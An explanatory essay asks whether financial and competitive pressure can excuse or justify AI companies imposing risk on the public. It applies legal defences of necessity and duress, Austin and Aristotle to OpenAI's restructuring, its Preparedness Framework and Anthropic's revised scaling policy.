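# Can financial pressure excuse an AI company for imposing risk on the public?

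## What is the difference between excusing a choice and justifying it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often say that investors, the cost of computing and competition from rivals make it hard to slow down. Their products may meanwhile impose risk on the public, meaning a chance of harm that nobody outside the company has agreed to bear. Whether financial pressure can excuse this is a question about blame. Moral philosophers have discussed acts under pressure since Aristotle, and criminal law has two old defences for people who say they had no choice. Necessity covers someone who breaks the law because circumstances leave only a worse course, and duress covers someone who commits a crime because another person threatens serious harm. Releasing a risky AI model need not be a crime, but the defences are still useful here because judges and legislators have had to spell out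 what "no choice" means.

Suppose an AI developer, the example firm, has six months of cash left, and its main investor will pay only if it releases a new model before finishing the safety tests. The directors release the model. If they later say "we were right to release", they are offering a justification. They claim that the act was right or permitted in the circumstances, because the firm's survival mattered enough or the risk was small enough. If they say "it was wrong, but you cannot blame us", they are offering an excuse. They admit the wrong but deny that they deserve blame, or full blame. People in trouble tend to confuse the two claims, which need different evidence.

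The best-known version of the distinction comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). When we justify an act, Austin wrote, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad"; when we excuse it, we admit that it was bad but do not accept full responsibility, or any. Austin's example is a dropped tea tray. Saying that an emotional storm was about to break out is a justification, since the crash served a purpose, while saying that there was a wasp is an excuse.

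Most of the excuses that Austin lists (a nudge, a slip, an accident) weaken the connection between the person and the act. None of these applies to the directors of the example firm, who met, looked at the accounts and decided. They need a more unusual excuse, under which they acted deliberately and wrongly but still do not deserve the blame. The scholarly dispute over duress is mainly about whether such an excuse is possible.

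The directors could also plead mitigation, which is a reason to blame or punish them less, though they still did wrong and are still responsible for it. Austin thought the word hovered "uneasily between partial justification and partial excuse". He also warned that few excuses clear anyone completely, and that the average one only moves a person "out of the fire into the frying pan". Someone who has broken a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. Likewise, directors who show that they released the model in a panic over payroll may only replace a charge of greed with one of bad planning.

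### What depends on the answer

Excuses and justifications both clear a person of blame when they succeed. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, contrasts them with diplomatic immunity, which does not exculpate at all, and adds that philosophers have found it hard to agree on exactly how the two differ. Their practical consequences are easier to tell apart.

One difference is whether others may copy the act. If the example firm was right to release, a rival with the same cash and the same investor would be right to do so too, and a regulator who accepted the argument should be willing to announce it to the whole industry in advance. An excuse gives no such permission. Theorists class duress as an excuse partly because they do not want other people to imitate the behaviour, according to *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress*. The difference matters a good deal when several companies face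 similar investors, because justifying one company's choice permits the others to make it too.

Justification and excuse also differ in whether others may resist. The German Criminal Code defines self-defence as defence against a present *unlawful* attack. Under section 34, which covers justifying necessity, the person who averts a danger does not act unlawfully, so nobody can claim self-defence against that person. Under section 35, which covers excusing necessity, the person commits an unlawful act but "acts without guilt", and the victim may fight back. Under section 29, each party to an offence answers for their own guilt, whatever the guilt of the others, so an accomplice cannot rely on someone else's excuse. In the example firm, an engineer who blocks a justified launch obstructs a permissible act, while an engineer who blocks a merely excusable launch prevents a wrong. If the launch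 is merely excusable, the contractor who helped to ship the model needs their own excuse.

An apology fits an excuse because it admits a wrong. Directors who think they were right can regret the harm but have nothing to apologise for. Even if they prove they were right, though, they may owe compensation to the people the model hurt. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template that a private body of lawyers adopted in 1962 for American states to draw on, provides in section 3.01 that a justification in criminal law leaves every civil remedy intact. That seems morally correct too, because being right to run a risk does not obviously entitle a company to leave the losses with strangers.

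The same Code allows a person to confine an attacker in self-defence only if they take all reasonable measures to end the confinement once they know it is safe to do so. By the same reasoning, both of the firm's pleas stop applying when the financial pressure ends. If a new investor appeared in the second month, the directors would have to withdraw the model until they had finished the tests. Until the pressure ends, directors who plead a justification have nothing to put right, but directors who plead an excuse already have a reason to look for a way to end the release, because they have conceded that it is wrong for as long as it lasts.

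### Necessity as a choice of evils

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code bears the title "Choice of Evils", and it is a pure justification. It has four parts:

- The person must believe that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm or evil, to themselves or to somebody else.
- That harm must be greater than the harm which the law they broke exists to prevent.
- No other provision may already deal with the specific situation.
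- The legislature must not have plainly meant to rule the justification out.

An honest mistake about whether an act was necessary does not by itself defeat the defence. But someone who was reckless or negligent in judging the necessity, or in bringing about the situation, loses the defence for any offence that requires only recklessness or negligence.

That last condition is likely to matter for a company that endangers the public, because endangerment offences usually depend on whether the defendant was reckless. The American Law Institute defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. Because the risk must be "unjustifiable", the directors' reasons for an early release already matter in deciding whether they were reckless. If those reasons were good enough, the directors were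 not reckless and need no defence. Reasons too weak to justify the risk at that stage would probably fail under section 3.02 as well.

The section does not require the danger to be imminent. Hawaii's legislature evidently thought this too loose, as its *Choice of evils* provision follows the model text closely but requires an "imminent" harm. Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the states with one restrict it heavily. Although the Code shaped American criminal law in many other respects, a company could not count on its version of necessity in most American courts.

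Section 34 of the German code, which is in force, is stricter about the weighing. The danger must be present, and there must be no other way to avert it. The interest the person protects must *substantially* outweigh the one they damage, and the act must be an adequate means to the end. But the section covers a wide range of interests, from life, limb and liberty to honour, property "or another legal interest". A threatened insolvency can therefore enter the comparison, though it then has to outweigh whatever the safety tests were there to protect.

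### Duress and excusing necessity

The rules on excuse are different, and the difference weakens the example firm's case. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code gives someone a defence of duress if another person coerced them by using or threatening unlawful force against them or a third party. The force or threat must be one that "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same situation could not have resisted. This standard is partly objective, so it is not enough to prove that these particular directors gave way. The defence is also unavailable to anyone who recklessly got into a situation where duress was probable.

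American common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case, is narrower again. *General Principles*, a section of the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*, lists five elements:

- Another person threatened to kill or gravely injure the defendant or a third party.
- The defendant reasonably believed that the threat was genuine.
- The threat was "present, imminent, and impending" at the time of the crime.
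- Compliance was the only reasonable escape.
- The defendant was not at fault in becoming exposed to the threat.

Even then the defence does not cover murder. A threat of economic hardship does not meet the first element, nor does a threat to property or reputation. Courts can also read "imminent" very strictly. In a Minnesota case described in the textbook, armed men had threatened a police informant before a drug trial, and someone had nearly run him over in the street. Afraid for his family, he lied on the witness stand. The court refused him the defence because he faced no immediate harm while testifying, though it said he would have had a claim if he had reasonably feared a shot through the courthouse window.

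German law reaches a similar result through different rules. Section 35 applies whether the danger comes from a human being or from nature, but the danger must be to the life, limb or liberty of the person who acts, a relative or someone close to them. It does not cover dangers to honour or property, which section 34 does. It also denies the excuse to anyone who could fairly be expected to accept the danger, particularly because they caused it or are in a special legal relationship, though a court may sometimes reduce their penalty.

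Under the two pairs of written rules, financial pressure can help justify an act but cannot help excuse it, even though a person asking for an excuse claims less. The rules allow financial pressure to be weighed against public safety in deciding whether the act was right, but exclude it from the start in deciding whether to excuse a wrong. A director who moves from "we were right" to "you cannot blame us" therefore gives up the only defense in which insolvency counts, at least in a criminal court.

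### The Canadian test and "morally involuntary" choices

Canadian judges treat necessity as an excuse, and their reasoning comes closest to what a company means when it says it had no choice. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship smuggling marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, headed for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing the drug into Canada, where they had never meant to take it. The court held that even smugglers could plead necessity. But it upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury to consider a central question, whether the smugglers had any reasonable legal alternative.

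Justice Dickson, who wrote for the majority, based the defence on moral involuntariness. The smugglers were physically able to leave the cargo aboard and take their chances with the sea, but this was not a realistic alternative. The case summary *Perka v The Queen* quotes Dickson's description of such a choice as "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts", and he thought it unjust to punish someone under that much pressure. The numbered version of the rule, which the Nova Scotia Courts quote from the judgment, requires that the act be inevitable and that there be no reasonable opportunity for a lawful course. Dickson wrote that "praise is indeed not bestowed, but pardon is", because the act remains wrong.

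The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Latimer* (2001) turned this into a three-part test: imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative, and proportionality between the harm inflicted and the harm avoided. Robert Latimer killed his twelve-year-old daughter, who had severe cerebral palsy and was thought to be in great pain, after learning that her doctors wanted to operate again. The court held that the defence failed on all three parts so clearly that the jury should not consider it. The operation did not threaten the girl's life. Latimer could lawfully have struggled on, with better pain relief or the help of an institution. Her death was a far graver harm than the suffering he wished to spare her.

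The court counted an alternative as reasonable even though it was miserable, so a company that is running out of money cannot rule out an alternative merely because it would hurt. The court also required the peril to be "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur", which is more than foreseeable or likely. Someone who clearly should have foreseen the peril and avoided it cannot claim that it was immediate. While the example firm has six months of cash, insolvency is too far off to meet this test. By the time it has a week of cash left, insolvency is close enough, but the directors have seen it coming for half a year.

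### Is duress an excuse at all?

Most commentators classify duress as an excuse, but Peter Westen and James Mangiafico argue that it is a justification. Hurd (2018) explains why the usual classification looks strange. Insanity, infancy, involuntary intoxication and mistake are complete excuses, and each points to a defect in what a particular person could understand or control. They excuse any act, however horrific. A person under duress has no such defect. They are a competent adult making a hard decision under pressure, like someone who acts in self-defence or chooses the lesser evil. Huigens (2004) rejects the justification view in *Duress Is Not a Justification*. Carter (2025) notes in *Decoding the Controversy Over Battered Woman Syndrome Evidence and Duress* that some jurisdictions treat duress as a justification and others as an excuse. The classification of necessity is also disputed,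 and *Necessity as a Justification* challenges how the judges in *Perka* classified it.

A hybrid view is probably the most plausible. Agule, in *Distinctive Duress*, observes that duress is an ordinary justification in some cases and an ordinary excuse in others. Rich (2018), in *Can Corporations Experience Duress*, sorts the cases by whether the coerced person chose the course with the least harm overall. When robbers kidnap a bank manager's child, the manager is right to open the vault because losing the money is less harmful than losing the child. Rich contrasts this with IG Farben, the German chemical company whose directors pleaded fear of the Nazi government when they were tried after the Second World War. Supplying poison for mass murder to protect one's own children is not the lesser evil, so a person who does it could at most be excused, on the ground that the law should not demand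 superhuman courage.

Under Rich's distinction between justification and excuse, the example firm needs an excuse only if releasing the model was the greater evil. Directors who plead an excuse therefore concede, at least for the sake of argument, that the danger to the public outweighed what they stood to lose. If Westen and Mangiafico are right, the directors are in a worse position, because duress would not help people who admit they did wrong. They would have to go back to arguing that the release was right.

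### The tests that the plea must pass

Moral blame need not follow criminal law in every detail, and a company might fairly object that a rule about gunmen is too narrow for a case about investors. But each of the legal conditions is there for a reason that survives outside court. If the directors say "it was wrong, but you cannot blame us", they have to be able to answer these questions:

1. What exactly did they stand to lose, and is it the kind of loss that can excuse? The written rules on duress and excusing necessity are limited to threats against people's bodies or liberty, so an excuse for lost funding needs an argument that those rules do not supply.
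2. Was the loss imminent and nearly certain when they released the model, or only likely at some later date?
3. Did they have a reasonable alternative, meaning a lawful course, even a costly one, that one could fairly expect them to take?
4. Would a person of reasonable firmness have given way, and was the danger they created in proportion to the loss they avoided? The Model Penal Code's section on duress sets no separate test of proportion, but the Canadian test does.
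5. Did they help to bring the pressure about? Such prior fault can weaken an excuse or remove it.

In a Canadian criminal trial, the accused must present enough evidence to raise the defence of necessity, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Public argument about AI companies has no such procedure. The company holds the accounts, the investor's terms and the unfinished test results, so it is fair to expect directors who plead financial pressure to produce these records.

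## What pressures have AI companies cited, and what did they use them to defend?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained in writing how money or competition changed their plans. OpenAI cited its need for capital when it first took on investors in 2019, and again in 2024 when it proposed to give them ordinary shares. In 2025 it cited its rivals in a rule that lets it relax its safeguards. Anthropic cited rivals in February 2026, when it withdrew a commitment to stop training models that it could not make safe enough. In nearly all of these statements, the company justifies its choice by arguing that it was better for the world than the alternative. A few passages only explain a decision or ask for help, so they are neither justification nor excuse.

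Most of the statements defend a change to a company's structure or safety rules, and few defend the release of a particular model. These changes still matter for public safety because a company's structure and rules determine who can stop a dangerous release and on what grounds.

### OpenAI takes on investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that meant to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It relied on donations, including $137 million in cash and a smaller amount in computing credits and discounts. OpenAI later said it had concluded that the most advanced AI would need far more computing power than donors would pay for. Its aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion.

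OpenAI's solution, announced in a post called *OpenAI LP* (2019), was a new company that could take money from investors but capped what they could earn. First-round investors could get back at most a hundred times their stake, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only board members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors or employees might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated a promise to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if that meant paying investors nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would be hard to prioritise.

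OpenAI offered a fairly careful justification. It admitted no wrong and argued that the mission required billions of dollars, which the new structure would bring in without letting investors decide how to pursue the mission.

The need for capital soon affected OpenAI's products as well as its structure. In 2019 the company said that it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. But OpenAI (2024) recalled in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that by 2020 it could not raise more capital without showing that its technology could earn revenue, "so we built our first product". Of the statements here, this is the closest to the position of the example firm, which releases a model because its investor insists. However, OpenAI gave reasons for thinking the release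 was right, and did not describe it as a wrong that it had been driven to. It said that the product taught it how different real-world safety is from what it had expected in the laboratory, and that the public began to benefit earlier.

### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI published that history on 27 December 2024 to argue for a second change, turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. This is an ordinary share-issuing company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. The corporation would "run and control" the business, while the non-profit would hold shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

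OpenAI said it needed to change its structure to raise money. It wrote that it once again needed "more capital than we'd imagined", and that investors putting in such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that, under the existing structure, the board could not directly take investors' interests into account, although in 2019 it had advertised much the same feature as a protection.

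OpenAI based its "need" for capital on the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI, which it said showed what it would take to keep pursuing the mission. It did not say that it would go bankrupt without the change. So it needed the capital to stay among the leading developers, and it claimed that its position among them was good for humanity. Anyone who doubts that claim has no reason to accept the need for capital as a defence. To offer an excuse instead, OpenAI would have had to say that giving up the non-profit's control was wrong, but that nobody in its position could have refused.

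Investors had attached conditions that could support such a claim. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to press reports, could ask for their money back if it did not complete a restructuring within two years. OpenAI did not mention this in the December post. On 31 March 2025 it announced a further round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese company SoftBank, and that sum could fall to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year. Together the two conditions put $26.6 billion in doubt. They show that OpenAI faced real financial pressure, but not necessarily that investors threatened it, since an investor is normally free to keep its money.

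In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that the non-profit's control was meant to protect the public from investors' influence. If that is right, investors' wish to remove the control is a poor reason for removing it, because OpenAI set it up to guard against such pressure. In 2019 OpenAI said it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved, which supports the critics. But it also said it might update its structure as the world changed, so it had promised to keep its purpose, though not every detail of the design.

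On 5 May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up part of the plan and said that the non-profit would keep control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The argument for removing the cap was again a justification, this one based on competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate the field, but not now that there were many.

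OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the corporation's board. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. SoftBank paid the last part of its commitment that December. This outcome weakens any claim that OpenAI had to end the non-profit's control to satisfy investors. In December 2024, OpenAI had presented issuing ordinary shares and ending that control as parts of one plan for raising capital. A year later, it had issued the shares and received the money while the non-profit kept control, at least formally.

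### Musk's lawsuit

The restructuring also led to a trial, in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and his deputy of turning it into a money-making business without Musk's knowledge. A nine-person jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" because there was enough evidence for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

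Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. He is right that the case turned on timing, since the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk, who owned a rival AI company, was suing to slow down a competitor, as The Next Web noted in *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. But Musk's motives would not settle whether his complaint was sound, and the jury did not decide that question. The verdict is therefore no evidence either way on whether a need for capital justified what OpenAI did with a charity's assets.

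### A rule for when rivals are less careful

The most explicit reference to competition with other developers is in OpenAI's safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards required for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier ("High" capability) or open new ones ("Critical" capability). OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

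OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself puts several conditions on such an adjustment:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

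This rule, headed "Marginal risk", assumes that safeguards on one model achieve less when a similar model is available without them, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the unguarded model. If OpenAI meets its own conditions, it will have added little danger and will not need an excuse. The rule is a justification written in advance, and it is stricter than the claim that "our rivals are doing it", which would permit a company to match the worst conduct in the industry.

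A weakness of OpenAI's rule is that if it justifies OpenAI in relaxing its safeguards, it justifies other companies in doing the same. Suppose a careless developer has raised the yearly chance of some disaster to 5%, and ten others then relax their safeguards in turn. Each adds a tenth of a percentage point and truthfully reports that the increase was not meaningful. The chance is now 6%, though no single company has broken the rule. The last condition requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival but doesn't specify how much stronger, so the minimum still depends on the least careful developer. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met, although it must do so publicly.

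Fortune (2025) reported immediate objections to the rule and asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, for comment. OpenAI nonetheless kept the rule. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, contains no exception for when rivals are careless. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until the company has taken further measures. But OpenAI states there that it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework as well. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still judging its newest model by the Preparedness Framework and linking to the April 2025 announcement. Two weeks earlier, it had said it would revise the framework, without saying what would happen to this rule.

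### Anthropic withdraws a commitment to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI and later withdrew it. It first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

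Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, splits the old commitment into two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also makes some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

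Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could increase the total risk. It reasons that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world "less safe". Whether a lone pause would be that futile is open to dispute, but Anthropic is clearly claiming that continuing would be the better course. The same policy requires it to publish regular risk reports explaining whether the risks of its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world", so the company has also committed to discussing its future decisions in terms of justification.

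Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

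The last of these would excuse a company that had promised to achieve the safeguards, because nobody can fairly blame a company for failing to do the impossible. Anthropic's old policy instead required it not to train or deploy the model without them, and it could refrain even if the safeguards were impossible. The commitment to stop would have mattered most in that case.

The announcement also does not show that competition had already left Anthropic with no alternative. Anthropic reported that it had put its existing safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs". It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. That may be a good reason to rewrite a policy, but as an excuse it would not meet the Canadian requirement that the peril be about to happen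 and virtually certain. The announcement does not mention investors or a shortage of money.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in remarks to *TIME* magazine that Futurism reprinted, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Kaplan added that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The first remark is a justification, since Kaplan denies that stopping would do any good. The second could have been the start of an excuse, but Kaplan did not go on to say that Anthropic ought to stop anyway.

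### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Futurism accused Anthropic of dropping its core safety commitment and suggested that it was following its rivals. Anthropic had already said in its announcement that the policy had always been a "living document". It also says it rejected the less honest option of defining the missing safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. Both sides have a point, because the commitment can be read in two ways. If Anthropic promised to obey its policy for as long as the policy was in force, it broke no promise by openly replacing it. But if it promised the public that it would stop when it could not make a model safe, it withdrew that promise before facing the hardest test of it.

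The second reading seems closer to what an ordinary reader would have understood by "a public commitment". It also explains why people valued the policy. A company's promise to be careful only while that suits its competitive position gives the public very little assurance. The point of promising without reference to rivals was that Anthropic would keep its word even when rivals were careless.

Changed circumstances sometimes release people from promises, but Anthropic would find it difficult to use that defence because, by its own account, it saw the problem when it made the commitment. It says it recognised in 2023 that the strictest safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be coordinating them by the time they were needed. That did not happen. The timing is also awkward, because on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change,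 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research.

Later versions have kept the new approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. According to Anthropic's public change log, version 3.1, of April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic added that this had also been true of version 3.0. The clarification answers readers who thought Anthropic had given up pausing. It also makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that it had no choice but to continue, since it has said it is free to stop.

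### What remains as a plea for excuse

The strongest support for such an excuse comes from the companies' employees. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included people with a say in what their companies do, such as Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

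The statement includes two parts of an excuse, a serious danger and a pressure that makes it hard to stop. It includes no admission that the companies are doing wrong, so it is an explanation and a request rather than an excuse. A company could easily add the admission by saying: "We are exposing the public to a risk that nobody should impose. We would stop if the others did. But if we stopped alone we would lose our funding and our place to someone worse, and you cannot blame us for refusing to do that."

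In the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide Claude's behaviour, Anthropic wrote that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition and limited time and resources shape its own efforts. It added that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless, which suggests that it did not intend these pressures as an excuse.

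Companies have practical reasons not to offer pressure as an excuse. Doing so would mean admitting wrongdoing, which could hurt them in court and would give customers and staff a reason to leave. An excuse also would not give them permission to continue, which they intend to do.

The companies' recent conduct also counts against the claim that they cannot slow down. In August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence about safety. It said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and it estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power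 as the work it monitored. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress to act, though "pacing is not stopping" (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). These steps are modest compared with the pause that Anthropic had once promised, but they were costly, and OpenAI took them while its rivals were still competing.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the US government to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the companies could coordinate. The request is equally consistent with a company hoping to be excused, which ought to be looking for a way to end the pressure, and with one that thinks it is justified, which may also prefer a slower race.

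All of this evidence concerns pressure from rivals. There is even less evidence on financial pressure alone, only two statements by OpenAI. It said that it built its first product because it had to show revenue, and it later said that investors needed ordinary shares. Neither statement is an excuse, because an excuse admits that the act was wrong, and OpenAI argued both times that the result was good for its mission.

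## What did Aristotle say about acts done under pressure?

None of the AI companies' statements is an excuse, so anyone who wants to test whether financial pressure could be one has to construct the argument from other sources. The usual starting point is a short passage in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Judges still draw on it, and Justice Dickson used Aristotle's words in his remark about praise and pardon in *Perka*.

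Aristotle wants to know which acts are voluntary, because people praise and blame one another only for those. Involuntary acts receive pardon and sometimes pity. He adds that legislators also need the distinction to set rewards and punishments.

### Force, the cargo and the tyrant

Aristotle says an act happens by force when its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries a man off or captors drag him somewhere. Di Nucci points out in *Aristotle and Double Effect* that, on the philosopher Donald Davidson's modern theory, such a movement is not an action.

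Aristotle reports that people disagree about whether the acts in two other, harder cases are voluntary. In one, a tyrant who has a man's parents and children in his power orders him to do something shameful. They will live if he does it and die if he refuses. In the other, a captain in a storm throws his cargo overboard to save himself and the crew.

Aristotle calls these acts mixed, but closer to voluntary. His example is a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this for its own sake, and to that extent the act is involuntary. But the captain chooses it at the time, and Aristotle thinks we have to judge an act by the moment it is done, since its purpose depends on the occasion. The captain also moves his own arms, and when a movement starts in a person, that person can make it or not. In the translation published as Standard Ebooks' *Book III*, the act is "involuntary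 in itself" but voluntary "now, and in preference to this alternative". The voluntary side counts for more because people only ever perform particular acts, and the captain willingly throws away this cargo in this storm.

By this standard the directors of the example firm act voluntarily. When they say "we had no choice", they can only mean that the other choice was very bad.

Aristotle's definition of a mixed act is too broad. Gillard (2018), in *Aristotle on Virtuous Disharmony*, reports Karen Nielsen's observation that people also take nasty medicine and tie their shoelaces without wanting to do either for its own sake. David Bostock objects that every act is a response to the circumstances of the time. Gillard proposes that a mixed act goes against a disposition that a good person has rightly acquired. A captain spends his working life looking after cargo, so throwing it away goes against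 such a disposition, while tying a shoelace does not. Gillard also discusses Karen Stohr's example of an employer who has to lay off half of a loyal staff to save a small business. The employer does the right thing but should still feel pain at doing it.

If Gillard is right, a company can't call a decision mixed unless it normally behaves otherwise. Suppose the example firm had also cut short the tests for its last four models. Releasing the fifth early would not go against the directors' habits, and the investor's demand would only have given them a new reason to do it.

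### Praise, blame and pardon

Aristotle gives four verdicts on people who commit mixed acts, depending on the deed and the pressure. People sometimes earn praise for enduring something shameful or painful for a great and noble end. They earn blame for enduring the worst indignities for an end that is trivial or not noble. They receive pardon when they do what they ought not to do under pressure that "overstrains human nature and which no one could withstand". And perhaps nothing can force a person to commit certain acts, because the person ought to die first, however painfully.

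Aristotle says some acts are so bad that even a terrible death would be preferable, and no amount of pressure excuses them. His example is Alcmaeon, who killed his mother in a play by Euripides. Aristotle finds the circumstances that supposedly compelled him absurd. The example leaves it unclear how far the limit depends on the act itself, because "absurd" describes Alcmaeon's reasons, and weak reasons would fail to excuse a lesser crime too. A company that exposed the public to a catastrophe would have to consider whether any pressure could excuse it, and one that took a smaller risk would still have to consider whether its reasons were good enough.

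In modern terms, praise corresponds to justification and pardon to excuse. Translators often render *sungnōmē*, the Greek word for pardon, as "forgiveness", but Phillips-Garrett (2017), in *Sungnōmē in Aristotle*, argues that "excuse" is closer. People can forgive someone who deserves blame, but on this reading *sungnōmē* is a correct judgment that the wrongdoer does not deserve blame. The judgment rests on fairness, so sympathy is neither necessary nor enough. A judge may feel sorry for a man who murdered his cruel father and still rightly blame him. If Phillips-Garrett is right, an account of the founders' sleepless nights would not excuse the example firm unless it also showed that blaming them was unfair.

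Phillips-Garrett finds a further condition in a later book of the *Ethics*, where Aristotle says that being overcome by strong pleasures or pains is pardonable provided that the person struggles against them, so difficulty alone does not excuse. The standard is what human beings in general can bear, not what the particular person can. Echeñique (2023), in *Aristotle on Compulsive Affections and the Natural Capacity to Withstand*, argues that Aristotle counts feelings beyond that limit as genuine compulsion. The Model Penal Code's "person of reasonable firmness" is a similar standard, though it is based on what a reasonably firm person could resist rather than what anyone could. Modern theorists of excuse disagree about why either standard should affect blame.

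Aristotle offers no formula for sorting cases and says it is sometimes hard to decide what a person should endure rather than do a given deed. He says it is harder still to stick to the decision, because the threatened evil is usually painful and the deed disgraceful.

### Are mixed acts right, or only pardonable?

Scholars disagree about Aristotle's view of acts done under pressure. Michael Stocker reads him as recognising acts that are right, even obligatory, and yet still shameful. This would make Aristotle an early source for the idea that philosophers call dirty hands. *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this as the idea that correct political action must sometimes conflict with profound moral norms. Martha Nussbaum likewise commends Aristotle for having no sympathy with people who avoid a necessary decision for fear of blame.

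Nielsen rejects this reading. She argues that, for Aristotle, a voluntary act that is right all things considered cannot also be shameful in the circumstances. Whether an act is shameful depends partly on the situation, so an act that would ordinarily be disgraceful may not be when it is the best thing to do. In her view, Aristotle does not ultimately accept "mixed act" as a category.

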